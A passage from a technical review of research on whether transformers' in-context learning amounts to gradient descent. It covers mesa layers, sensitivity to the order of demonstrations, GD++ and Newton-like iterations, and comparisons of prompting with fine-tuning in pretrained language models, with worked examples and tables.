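They then gave the trained transformers ordinary regression prompts, with alternating inputs and labels. The error fell as the number of demonstrations grew, although the models had never trained on such prompts. But the first layer pairs every token with the next one. In the running example, it would correctly pair (1, 0) with its label 2, but would also wrongly pair that 2 with the next input, (1, 1). A prompt with n demonstrations contains n − 1 of these false pairs. Reordering the demonstrations changes the false pairs, so the answer depends on order for a reason unrelated to online descent. Adding a trained separator token after each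 demonstration reduced the error considerably.

### The mesa layer and MesaNet

If many layers together approximate least squares, a single layer could be designed to compute it directly. Von Oswald and colleagues called theirs the mesa layer. At each position it uses the matrix

M = V Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

which is the least-squares solution with a penalty on large weights. The layer can update the inverse as each new pair arrives, so it reads a text one token at a time, just as the delta rule does. For given keys and values, however, the final matrix doesn't depend on their order. The delta rule depends on order because it keeps only its current weights. The mesa layer also keeps track of how the keys overlap, so it can revise what it learned from earlier pairs.

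On the artificial sequences, one softmax layer followed by one mesa layer outperformed every other model tested, including the seven-layer transformers. But the mesa layer had to update the inverse one token at a time, which made training slow, and the update became unstable if the layer gradually forgot old pairs. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems by computing the answer for each query with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that can handle many positions at once. The new layer is designed to be able to give older pairs less weight, which makes their order matter again.

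They trained models with about a billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text. In this comparison, gated linear attention is linear attention that learns how quickly to forget:

| Model | Recalling facts from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 39.6% | 7.3% |
| DeltaNet | 40.5% | 7.9% |
| MesaNet | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Softmax transformer | 52.3% | 7.0% |

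MesaNet's average perplexity on texts of the training length matched the transformer's. It predicted early tokens better than the transformer and later tokens worse. MesaNet was much worse at recall, which suggests that even an optimal matrix of fixed size is a poor substitute for storing every key and value. MesaNet also needs more computation. The researchers trained it with 30 solver steps per query, although a stopping rule later reduced this to about nine on average without loss of quality.

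### Order as a test of equivalence

Shen and colleagues used the order of demonstrations to test whether in-context learning could be gradient descent. They proved that if training a model on demonstrations always gave the same outputs as putting them in the original model's prompt, reordering the demonstrations would have to change both outputs by the same amount. Batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples, so reordering them doesn't change its output. If reordering the demonstrations in a prompt does change a model's output, in-context learning in that model is not equivalent to batch gradient descent.

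They measured this in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, using eight demonstrations from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics. They put the demonstrations in 10 random orders and recorded how much the probability of each possible next token varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations in different orders, using Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch. The model's outputs varied much more with the order of the demonstrations in the prompt than with their order in training. The same was true of Qwen-7B and GPT-J, and when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer.

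Newer models are still sensitive to order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on 10 sets of demonstrations, each in 10 orders. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. For AG News, both figures were about 2.7 points. GPT-5-nano was slightly more sensitive to the order of the demonstrations than to the choice of demonstrations.

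A single linear attention layer without position encodings is insensitive to example order, and so is the deep algorithm that transforms the test input. Both are counterexamples to Shen and colleagues' suggestion that order sensitivity is to be expected in any causal model because each token depends only on earlier tokens. Good prediction does not require order sensitivity either. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that if the demonstrations are independent draws from the same task, averaging a model's predictions over all orders never increases its expected error.

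It may still be hard for a transformer to learn to ignore order completely. It could do this by undoing any shuffle and processing the demonstrations in a standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a causal model made only of attention layers can't learn to do this, although extra blank tokens in the input make it possible. Position encodings are another obstacle. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that transformers with identical position encodings came closer to ignoring order, and still did well on regression when the inputs and labels differed from those in training.

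### What the order argument excludes

However, gradient descent need not use batches. Akyürek and colleagues' construction takes a step on one demonstration at a time, and Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their models on one example at a time, in prompt order. Both procedures depend on order, so the theorem alone does not rule them out.

Shen and colleagues reply that SGD and Adam were still much less sensitive to order than in-context learning was. However, they trained for 200 passes over the demonstrations and measured sensitivity every 20 passes, whereas a model reads its prompt only once. Repeated passes tend to erase the effect of order. In the running example, the two orders give predictions 2.75 apart after one online pass, but only about 0.01 apart after 20. Shen and colleagues also found that sensitivity fell as training went on. The gap after one pass grows with the square of the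 learning rate, so a fair test of the online theory would use a single pass, with a learning rate high enough to change the model's answers about as much as the prompt does.

Comparing the amount of variation is also a weaker test than the theorem allows, because two procedures could have equal standard deviations and still give different probabilities for every order. If in-context learning were equivalent to some online procedure, any order of examples that made "sports" more probable in the prompt would have to make it more probable by the same amount in training.

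The argument does rule out full-batch fine-tuning of all or part of the model on the demonstrations. It also rules out an exact least-squares fit to them, even one computed a token at a time, because the fit would not depend on their order.

In an ordinary prompt, the implicit update inside a layer can be a batch step on the keys and values, i.e. a plain sum, and still change when the demonstrations swap places. The keys and values themselves depend on the order, because earlier layers have mixed information from preceding demonstrations into them. This mixing also means that the update's training examples are no longer the demonstrations themselves. Fine-tuning would process each film review on its own, whereas in a prompt the second review's keys and values already contain information from the first. The Batch-ICL method removes the dependence on order by processing each demonstration in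 a separate forward pass.

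## Whether stacked layers amount to several gradient steps

Stacked layers that can each take one gradient step on the demonstrations amount to several steps only if they all update the same implicit model. Each layer must also pass on the errors that remain after its update, so that the next can compute its step from those errors instead of the original labels. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if each took such a step, a single forward pass could do a fair amount of training.

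### Carrying the errors forward

The layer that von Oswald and colleagues constructed for regression meets these conditions by changing the labels instead of storing new weights. For squared error,

½ Σᵢ ‖(W + ΔW) xᵢ − yᵢ‖² = ½ Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔW xᵢ)‖²

so changing the weights by ΔW has the same effect on the loss as subtracting ΔW xᵢ from each label, as the layer does. The next layer can then start again from zero weights, with the unexplained part of each label as its new label. With a step size of ½, three such layers change the last entries of the running example's tokens as follows:

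| Layers | Input (1, 0), label 2 | Input (1, 1), label −1 | Test input (3, 1) | Sum of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 | (0.75, −1) |
| 3 | 1 | −0.625 | −1.625 | (1, −1.375) |

The test token accumulates the negative of the prediction. No token contains the weights in the last column, but they equal the weights that three gradient steps would produce. If the layers did not change the demonstrations' labels, each later layer would repeat the first update, as happens with the inner-product loss.

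The layers don't need identical weights. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, let each layer ℓ compare inputs through its own matrix Aℓ, so that the score of demonstration i is xᵢᵀAℓx. They proved that the stack then takes one preconditioned step per layer:

W ← W − ∇L(W) Aℓ

Different layers can therefore use different keys and queries and still work on the same model, as long as every layer takes its values from the remaining errors and writes its output back to the same entry.

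### What trained stacks learn

Von Oswald and colleagues trained two kinds of stack on their regression task, a looped model that applied the same linear-attention layer twice and a five-layer model with separate weights for each layer. They compared these with two and five steps of ordinary gradient descent, using tuned learning rates. Early in training the models behaved much like gradient descent, but they ended up more accurate.

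A variant that the researchers call GD++ described the finished models much better. In GD++, each layer also changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← (I − γ X Xᵀ) xⱼ

Here the columns of X are the demonstrations' inputs, and γ is a small positive number. A single attention head can do this along with the gradient step if its values contain both the inputs and the errors.

GD++ helps because it makes the curvature of the loss more even across directions. In the running example, X Xᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues, which measure the curvature, are 2.62 and 0.38, so their ratio, the condition number, is 6.9. The step size has to be small enough for the steep direction, which makes progress slow in the flat one. Even with the best fixed step size, each step leaves about 75% of the error in each direction. GD++ changes each eigenvalue λ to λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks the large ones most. With γ =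 0.2, the eigenvalues become 0.59 and 0.33, and their ratio falls to 1.8. With the best step size for the new inputs, each step leaves only 29% of the error.

GD++ still trains a single linear model, because the new inputs are linear functions of the old ones. In terms of the original inputs, the second layer takes a gradient step multiplied by (I − γXXᵀ)². This factor is also a preconditioner, but the model computes it from the prompt, whereas training fixes the matrices Aℓ.

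The looped model matched GD++ inside and outside its training distribution with a single learning rate and a single γ. The average of the trained and constructed weights worked as well, which is good evidence that the two use the same mechanism. The five-layer model also matched GD++ almost perfectly, but only after the researchers tuned both values separately for each layer. Averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss. The simple rescaling that aligned the smaller models was no longer enough, so the evidence for the deeper model comes only from its predictions.

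### What theory has proved about deeper models

Proving that gradient descent is optimal is much harder for several layers than for one. Ahn and colleagues first restricted the layers to changing only the labels, not the inputs. For two such layers, with symmetric matrices Aℓ and standard normal inputs and hidden weights, they proved that some optimal solution takes gradient steps with a separate step size for each input coordinate.

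The results for more layers are weaker. If the inputs have covariance Σ and the hidden weights have covariance Σ⁻¹, the gradient of the training loss gets arbitrarily close to zero at some settings where every Aℓ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹. But a critical point need not be a minimum, and the loss can have several. Similar critical points exist when the layers can also change the inputs, and these correspond to GD++ if Σ is the identity.

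Experiments suggest that training reaches these points. In three-layer models with five inputs, the matrices converged to multiples of Σ⁻¹ and the loss fell almost to zero. When the layers could also transform the inputs, later layers took larger steps. This makes sense because the inputs are better conditioned by then, so larger steps are safe.

Looped models are easier to analyse because all their layers share the same weights. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best looped linear model of a restricted form takes one preconditioned gradient step per loop, and that gradient flow gets close to this solution when the inputs are standard normal. However, the paper's description of the optimum requires a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the number of loops.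 For five inputs and two loops, it requires about 41 million demonstrations.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, pointed out that the resulting error bound was worse than what one layer can achieve in a single step. They proved a better bound, under which looping does help, even when the number of demonstrations is only slightly larger than the number of inputs. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) also avoids the exponential requirement, for a closely related task. Its error bound after T loops is proportional to exp(−T/(2κ)), where κ is the condition number. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 46 loops if κ is 10, but 460 if κ is 100.

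### Faster than gradient descent

A standard transformer with a dozen layers can solve badly conditioned problems that would take gradient descent hundreds of steps, far more than one step per layer allows. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that trained transformers do something closer to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

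The version they tested, iterated Newton, repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XXᵀ:

M ← 2M − M S M

The weights are then M Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Each iteration squares the remaining error, I − MS. If M starts as the step size times the identity, k iterations therefore give the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps. In the running example, with a step size of ½, both methods start from the prediction after one gradient step:

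| Further steps or iterations | Gradient descent | Iterated Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 2.09 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 3.00 |

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture, including softmax and the causal mask, on regression with 20 inputs and up to 40 demonstrations. To measure progress inside the model, they froze it and trained a new linear readout for each layer. For each layer and algorithm, they then looked for the number of steps at which the algorithm's errors were most similar to the readout's.

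From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares. LSTMs trained in the same way did not improve from layer to layer, so training a network does not guarantee this progress.

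The researchers also trained models on badly conditioned inputs, with a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. The directions changed randomly from prompt to prompt, so no preconditioner fixed during training could have corrected the bad conditioning.

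These results rule out one ordinary gradient step per layer as an explanation of this model, but they don't show that it uses Newton's method. Fu and colleagues found a similar linear match with BFGS, which builds its own estimate of the curvature, and they claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k iterations of Newton's method exactly. But the trained model must work differently, because that construction uses relu attention without a causal mask and needs a layer for each iteration, whereas the trained model made about three iterations' worth of progress per layer.

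GD++ is plausibly related to what the trained transformer does. Each step of ordinary gradient descent raises the highest power of S in the solution by one, while each step of iterated Newton roughly doubles it. GD++ transforms the inputs before each new step, which roughly triples the highest power of S in the new inputs' matrix XXᵀ. Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic iterated Newton by approximating the inverse implicitly. The gradient descent and Newton accounts are therefore more similar than their names suggest. A GD++ layer does take a gradient step, but much of its speed comes from transforming the inputs, which ordinary gradient descent doesn't do.

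A small model may also compute the answer more directly. Least squares requires a division, or more generally a matrix inverse, which gradient descent approximates with many multiplications and additions. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear-attention transformer that outputs the least-squares estimate for a simple regression problem. It also reports low test error for a small trained transformer that may have had too few layers for enough gradient steps. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a closed-form construction with masked linear attention. However, the trained model's test inputs came from the training distribution, where several algorithms can give nearly the same predictions.

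### Outside the training distribution

Gradient descent from zero weights, GD++, iterated Newton and least squares all give predictions that are linear in the labels, which is easy to test. Multiplying every label in a prompt by ten multiplies the prediction by ten and the squared error by 100.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found that a standard 12-layer transformer trained on regression does not behave this way. When they made the labels ten times as large, its squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸, a million times the 100-fold increase that linearity would produce. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept about the same order of accuracy. They left the input distribution unchanged, so the usual explanation, that the learning rate no longer suits the inputs, does not apply.

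They also tested whether more layers lead to more accurate answers, as more gradient steps would. On problems with 5 inputs and 20 demonstrations, accuracy at first improved faster than with gradient descent, in line with Fu and colleagues' results. The gains then faded, and models with 32 and 64 layers were about equally accurate. The best squared error was about 10⁻⁸, roughly a million times the error that gradient descent eventually reaches at the same numerical precision.

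An error of 10⁻⁸ is small enough for most purposes, and Fu and colleagues suggest that training then puts little pressure on later layers to reduce it further. The failure with larger labels is more informative because it shows that the model learned an approximation that holds over the range of its training data rather than the algorithm itself. This counts against an exact Newton method as much as against exact gradient descent.

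Softmax may be one obstacle to implementing gradient steps in stacked layers, because each step multiplies errors by inputs. Liu and colleagues proved that a single softmax attention head cannot compute even the square of a number exactly for all inputs. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned to copy and to apply linear maps with errors below 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer only reached an error of about 10⁻⁶ on multiplication.

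Linear attention can multiply exactly, but standard training still did not find a precise solution. Liu and colleagues had to train a three-layer linear-attention model directly on the result of one gradient step, using a special procedure to reduce training noise. Applied repeatedly, such models had errors about 100,000 times lower than those of standard transformers. They used three layers for each step, so the number of layers is not a reliable count of gradient steps, even in a model known to take them. In the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, a step on a single demonstration also takes several layers.

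### Steps across generated tokens

A transformer can also repeat a computation by generating text. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate results before its answer, running all its layers again for each new token. The weights stay the same each time, as in a looped model, and the results of earlier steps are available in the context.

Huang and colleagues studied this with a single linear-attention layer that has to output the hidden weights of a regression problem. Each generated token contains the current estimate w, which the layer includes in its query. The score for demonstration i is the error xᵢᵀw − yᵢ, and the values are the inputs multiplied by minus the learning rate. Attention therefore adds up errors times inputs, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, but the scores and values swap roles. In the running example, the layer would generate (0.5, −0.5), then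 (0.75, −1), then (1, −1.375). The layer can recompute the errors from the original demonstrations each time, so it doesn't have to rewrite the labels.

Without intermediate tokens, the best such layer takes one gradient step. With them, it can take several, and the number needed for an accurate estimate grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. Huang and colleagues proved that training can find this solution from suitable initial weights, but their training data included the correct result of every gradient step. The theorem shows that the layer can learn to imitate these steps, but not that it would learn them without those results.

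In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) trained a simplified linear-attention layer without that help to estimate the hidden weights in one step, then applied it repeatedly at test time. The learned layer multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on its training tasks. Whether further steps improve the estimate depends on how many tasks the layer trained on and how many demonstrations the prompt contains.

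With too few training tasks, the error falls over the initial steps but then grows, because repetition amplifies the flaws in the learned matrix. Takanami and Pehlevan call this overthinking. For noiseless labels, their formula puts the threshold for avoiding it at 3.5 training tasks per input if each prompt has two demonstrations per input, and at about 1.6 if it has four. With enough tasks but fewer demonstrations than inputs, the error levels off, since the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the weights. With unlimited training tasks, each further step eventually reduces the squared error by about 11% for two demonstrations per input, and by about 67% for ten.

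These results apply to very large problems, and part of the derivation has not been rigorously proved, although simulations agree closely with it. Models with full linear or softmax attention and 50 inputs also showed improvement, overthinking and levelling off under similar conditions, but the error fell more gradually with softmax. In every case, the intermediate tokens were numerical estimates of the weights. A language model's chain of thought consists of words, and the theory does not imply that each sentence is a gradient step.

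### Pretrained language models

The layers of a pretrained language model need not all update the same implicit model. When Dherin and colleagues rewrite the effect of the context as weight changes, each block gets a change to its own feed-forward weights. A model with 96 blocks therefore gets one change to each of 96 matrices, whereas 96 steps of gradient descent on one linear model would change the same matrix 96 times. Each block's change depends on the earlier ones, because its input comes from the previous block, but the changes don't add up to a single trained matrix.

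Keys and queries can differ, as Ahn and colleagues' matrices Aℓ allow, but they have to fit together. Suppose the second layer in the running example receives the correct errors, 1.5 and −1, but its keys swap the two entries of each input while its queries don't. With a step size of ½, it adds (−0.5, 0.25) to the implicit weights, and half the sum of squared errors rises from 1.625 to 2.28. Each layer's update is still a sum of outer products with the actual errors as values, but the second layer reverses much of the first layer's reduction in error.

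The requirement on the values is stricter. In a stack that takes successive gradient steps, the first demonstration's value shrinks as the layers account for more of its label, from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 in the running example. For film reviews, the part of the value at "positive" that represents the label should shrink in later layers if the earlier ones have made that label predictable from the review. If later layers keep adding the same label information, or use their values for grammar or for recognizing the task, they are not continuing the same gradient descent.

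The evidence from pretrained models is thin. Fu and colleagues note that language models also make better predictions in later layers, which is consistent with an iterative algorithm. But Ahn and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Jastrzebski and colleagues that representations in successive layers of deep networks approximately follow gradient descent. Gradual improvement from layer to layer is therefore not specific to learning from demonstrations.

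*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) takes a more direct approach, giving TinyLlama, a pretrained language model with 1.1 billion weights, artificial regression problems and comparing its squared error with that of one gradient step and of GD++. It also uses sine waves, which a linear model cannot fit. Matching errors would again be weak evidence, and the test can't show whether successive layers take successive steps because it measures only the final output.

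Fu and colleagues' layerwise readouts would be more informative on a pretrained model, especially if the researchers also changed the scale of the labels. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) provides another useful tool by blocking all attention to the instructions and demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards. The model must then complete the translation using only what it has stored in the tokens of the test input. In von Oswald and colleagues' stack, the test token needs the demonstrations at every step, so blocking the third layer in the running example would leave the prediction at 1.25 instead of 1.63. In Fu and colleagues' Newton construction, the test token reads the result only near the end, so blocking the last few layers would remove the answer. If a language model identifies the task in its early layers and carries it out in the rest, blocking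 the later layers should make little difference.

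## Comparing prompts with fine-tuning in pretrained language models

In the regression experiments, researchers could compare a small model's weights with weights known to perform gradient descent. This has not been feasible for pretrained language models, so most of the evidence comes from comparing two copies of the same model. Researchers put demonstrations in the prompt of one copy, fine-tune the other on the same demonstrations, and measure how similarly the two copies process test inputs. If both copies have learned the task, some similarity is inevitable, so each measure needs a baseline.

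### Dai and colleagues' four measures

Dai and colleagues tested their theory on two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. Three of the six tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews, one of them on a five-point scale. The other three were to decide whether a sentence was subjective, identify the topic of a news article, and judge whether one statement followed from another. They fine-tuned the models in a single ordered pass over the demonstrations, changing only the key and value projections. For each task, they tried 36 learning rates and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy.

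Even so, prompting was much more accurate. The average accuracies over the six tasks were:

| | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Prompted | 75.5% | 76.5% |

The gap was widest for the smaller model on SST2, a set of film-review sentences, where prompting reached 92.7% and fine-tuning 73.9%. The model scored 70.5% with neither, so fine-tuning improved its score by less than a sixth as much as prompting did. Fine-tuning was slightly more accurate for the larger model on the task of judging whether one statement follows from another.

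Dai and colleagues looked for similarity beneath these differences with four measures:

| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of fine-tuning's corrections | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention scores within the test input | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
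| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random weights |

Recall is the percentage of test inputs that the prompted model got right, among those that the model got wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning. If the prompted model's successes were unrelated to fine-tuning's corrections, recall would equal the prompted model's overall accuracy, which makes that accuracy a natural baseline. Recall was 10 percentage points above the baseline for the smaller model and 13 above it for the larger.

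Most of that excess comes from two tasks, the five-point film reviews and the task of judging whether one statement follows from another, which has only 56 validation examples. On the other four tasks, recall exceeded accuracy by about two points on average in both models. For the smaller model on SST2, recall was slightly lower than accuracy, at 91.8% compared with 92.7%. The prompted model therefore correctly answered most of the examples that fine-tuning corrected mainly because its overall accuracy was high.

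The second measure uses the output of each attention layer at the last token. Dai and colleagues subtracted the output without demonstrations from both the prompted and the fine-tuned outputs, then took the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The average cosines of 0.19 and 0.23 correspond to angles of 79° and 77°, so the differences were closer to perpendicular than parallel, but clearly more similar in direction than random ones.

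The third measure compares attention scores before softmax, from the last token to the rest of the test input. The prompted model's scores were more similar to the fine-tuned model's than to those of the original model without demonstrations. Without the news task, though, the difference in similarity shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06 in the smaller model and from 0.08 to 0.03 in the larger.

The fourth measure compares how the two copies rank the demonstrations' tokens. The fine-tuned copy has no demonstrations in its prompt, so Dai and colleagues recorded the training tokens' query vectors during fine-tuning and took their dot products with the test input's query. The rank correlation was 0.19, which means the two rankings agreed on about 60% of token pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Even a higher correlation would be weak evidence about gradients, because the calculation leaves out the error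 signals. Two tokens could have the same dot product even if training on one raised the correct answer's probability and training on the other lowered it.

### Similarity without learning

Deutch and colleagues showed that the random changes in the second measure are too weak a baseline. Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

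Suppose the output without demonstrations is (1, 0, 0). Prompting adds (0, √3, 0) to it, and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, √3). These two additions are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero. But the new outputs, (1, √3, 0) and (1, 0, √3), both have length 2. Scaling them to length one and then subtracting the original gives

(−½, √3/2, 0) and (−½, 0, √3/2)

Both changes have length one, so their cosine is their dot product, ¼. The scaling shrank the part of each output that came from the original, so both changes now seem to point partly away from the original.

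More generally, two additions of equal length that are perpendicular to each other and to the original output score a similarity of (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine between the original and new outputs. This is about 0.15 when the additions are as long as the original output, and it approaches ½ as they grow. Random changes could therefore reach Dai and colleagues' scores if they were large enough. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

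The attention-score measure has the opposite problem. It compares the scores themselves instead of how they changed, so whatever the two copies share from pretraining can dominate the result. Deutch and colleagues therefore subtracted the scores obtained without demonstrations from both sets of scores, which gave an average similarity of 0.267.

They also repeated the comparison on models with random weights. An untrained model cannot learn from demonstrations, so any similarity between its prompted and fine-tuned versions must have another cause. A third version kept the trained embeddings and layer normalization but had random weights elsewhere. Averaged over the five tasks for which they report all three versions, the similarities are:

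| | Pretrained | Only embeddings and normalization trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The untrained model scored as high as the pretrained one on attention outputs, so this measure gives no evidence that pretraining taught the model gradient descent. The attention scores are less clear, because the pretrained model had a higher average and came first on three of the five tasks. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models do at least as well therefore fits only the attention outputs. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the pretrained model uses gradient descent, since a measure that can't detect gradient descent would give the same result whether or not the model used it.

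### Gradients depend on later layers

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out a difference in how information flows through the model. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that the input 1 gives the output ab. Let a be 1 and the target 4. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step changes a by

0.1 × (4 − ab) × b

The value of a rises by 0.4 if b is 2 and falls by 1.2 if b is −2. The correct change to the first layer therefore depends on the second, which has not run yet when a forward pass reaches the first. In a forward pass, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers, a property Deutch and colleagues call layer causality.

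Pretraining could in principle build some information about b into the first layer. But the step also depends on the final error for the current demonstration, which the first layer would have to predict. The regression models don't have this problem because their implicit model is linear and each token carries its own error. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) showed that a transformer can use its layers to run the forward and backward passes of a smaller transformer, but Deutch and colleagues know of no evidence that real models do this.

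They designed a form of fine-tuning that respects layer causality. After each attention layer, the model's own output head uses that layer's output to predict the next token. The prediction error changes only that layer's weights and isn't passed back to earlier layers. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, this method raised the similarity of changes in attention output from 0.102 to 0.167 and the similarity of changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336, though both fell on the news task.

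Even a similarity of 0.167 corresponds to an angle of about 80°, and the improvement may have little to do with causality. The layer-by-layer gradients were much larger than ordinary ones, but Deutch and colleagues used the same learning rates for both methods. They also compared layer-by-layer descent only with untrained models that had received ordinary fine-tuning. On two tasks, the model whose only trained parts were its embeddings and normalization still had a higher similarity in attention output. Applying layer-by-layer descent to an untrained model would show how much of the gain depends on pretraining.

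All these measures assume that every layer takes a gradient step on its own weights. If only a few layers did so, averaging over all layers could hide the effect.

### Do pretrained weights look like the constructions?

Some choices of weights make a model perform gradient descent. To test whether ordinary pretraining also leads to gradient descent, Shen and colleagues first compared the weights of real models with those in the published constructions.

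In von Oswald and colleagues' layer, the key and query matrices consist almost entirely of zeros. Shen and colleagues scaled this layer up to the size of LLaMA-7B, with 4,096 entries for the input and as many for the label. Each matrix would then have about 67 million entries, only 4,096 of them nonzero. In LLaMA and another open model, GPT-J, a much smaller fraction of the entries was close to zero.

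The construction isn't the only one possible, which weakens this argument. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) keeps the first entry of a vector and sets the second to zero. After a 45° rotation of the coordinates, the matrix for the same operation has rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), with no zeros. There is no obvious reason for a language model to store inputs and labels in separate entries of its vectors, so its weights could be dense even if it used exactly this algorithm. A fairer test would use a property that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of the matrices.

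Another objection is that the construction's projection matrix contains η/n, so the matrix would have to change with the number of demonstrations n. As noted earlier, softmax largely removes this difficulty.

Shen and colleagues also examined GPT-J at several points between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining. Its attention weights kept changing, while its accuracy with eight demonstrations stayed about the same. They concluded that in-context learning does not depend on one setting of the weights, so proving an equivalence for a single setting is not enough. The conclusion is sound, but changing weights are compatible with gradient descent. For example, doubling the keys and halving the queries changes the weights but not the gradient descent step.

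### Comparing the output probabilities

Shen and colleagues' direct comparison of outputs is more informative. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight demonstrations from four classification tasks in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations for 200 passes. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, because that is where von Oswald and colleagues' construction puts the implicit model's weights. They compared accuracy, the ten most probable next tokens, and the probabilities of the tokens that appeared in both lists.

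On most tasks, prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster with more demonstrations. The prompted and fine-tuned models' lists of probable tokens also had less in common than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning on news topics was similar in models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

This is a stricter test than Dai and colleagues' recall, because two models can choose the same label and still assign very different probabilities to everything else. However, Shen and colleagues found that most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes also had little in common. Fine-tuning therefore has no single output to compare a prompt with. A prompt that matches some fine-tuned models poorly may still match another well, and Shen and colleagues could not try fine-tuning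 every possible subset of the weights.

The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning tends to overfit with so few examples. Increasing the training examples from 8 to 512 raised its accuracy from 42% to 69% on news topics and from 49% to 75% on film reviews. They describe the higher accuracies as comparable to those from prompting with far fewer demonstrations. LLaMA's context window was too short for 512 demonstrations, so they could not compare the methods at that size.

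One explanation is that the model learns more from each example in a prompt than from the same example in fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues favour another explanation, that the demonstrations help the model recognize a task it has already learned. With only one demonstration, prompting and fine-tuning had nearly the same accuracy but different output probabilities, and the version of fine-tuning that matched prompting's accuracy varied from task to task.

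A better test than either would combine Dai and colleagues' single ordered pass of fine-tuning, which is closer to what a model might plausibly do while reading, with Shen and colleagues' more demanding output measures. Using untrained models and repeated fine-tuning runs as baselines would make it stronger still.

### One gradient step in newer models

If reading a text amounted to taking one ordinary gradient step on it, actually taking that step should have about the same effect as reading. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tested this in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* with the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. They either put a passage in the prompt or took one gradient step on it, then asked the model a question about the passage. The model had already had some training on the question format.

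On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, accuracy was 87.7% with the passage in the prompt and 47.3% after the gradient step. On a task that required continuing a Wikipedia text, the figures were 43.0% and 29.1%. Models can also draw inferences from a prompt that they often can't draw after fine-tuning. A model with "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars" in its prompt can usually name the first person to walk on Mars, but one trained on that sentence often can't, because the question reverses the order of the name and the description.

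Zhang and colleagues then trained the model's starting weights so that a single gradient step would work better. Accuracy after the step rose to 58.6% on SQuAD and 37.2% on the continuation task. Restricting both this training and the gradient step to low-rank changes raised accuracy further, to 72.0% and 38.3%. Suitable starting weights can therefore bring a gradient step closer to prompting, but ordinary pretraining did not produce them. This reverses Shen and colleagues' distinction, since the question here is whether gradient descent can imitate a prompt.

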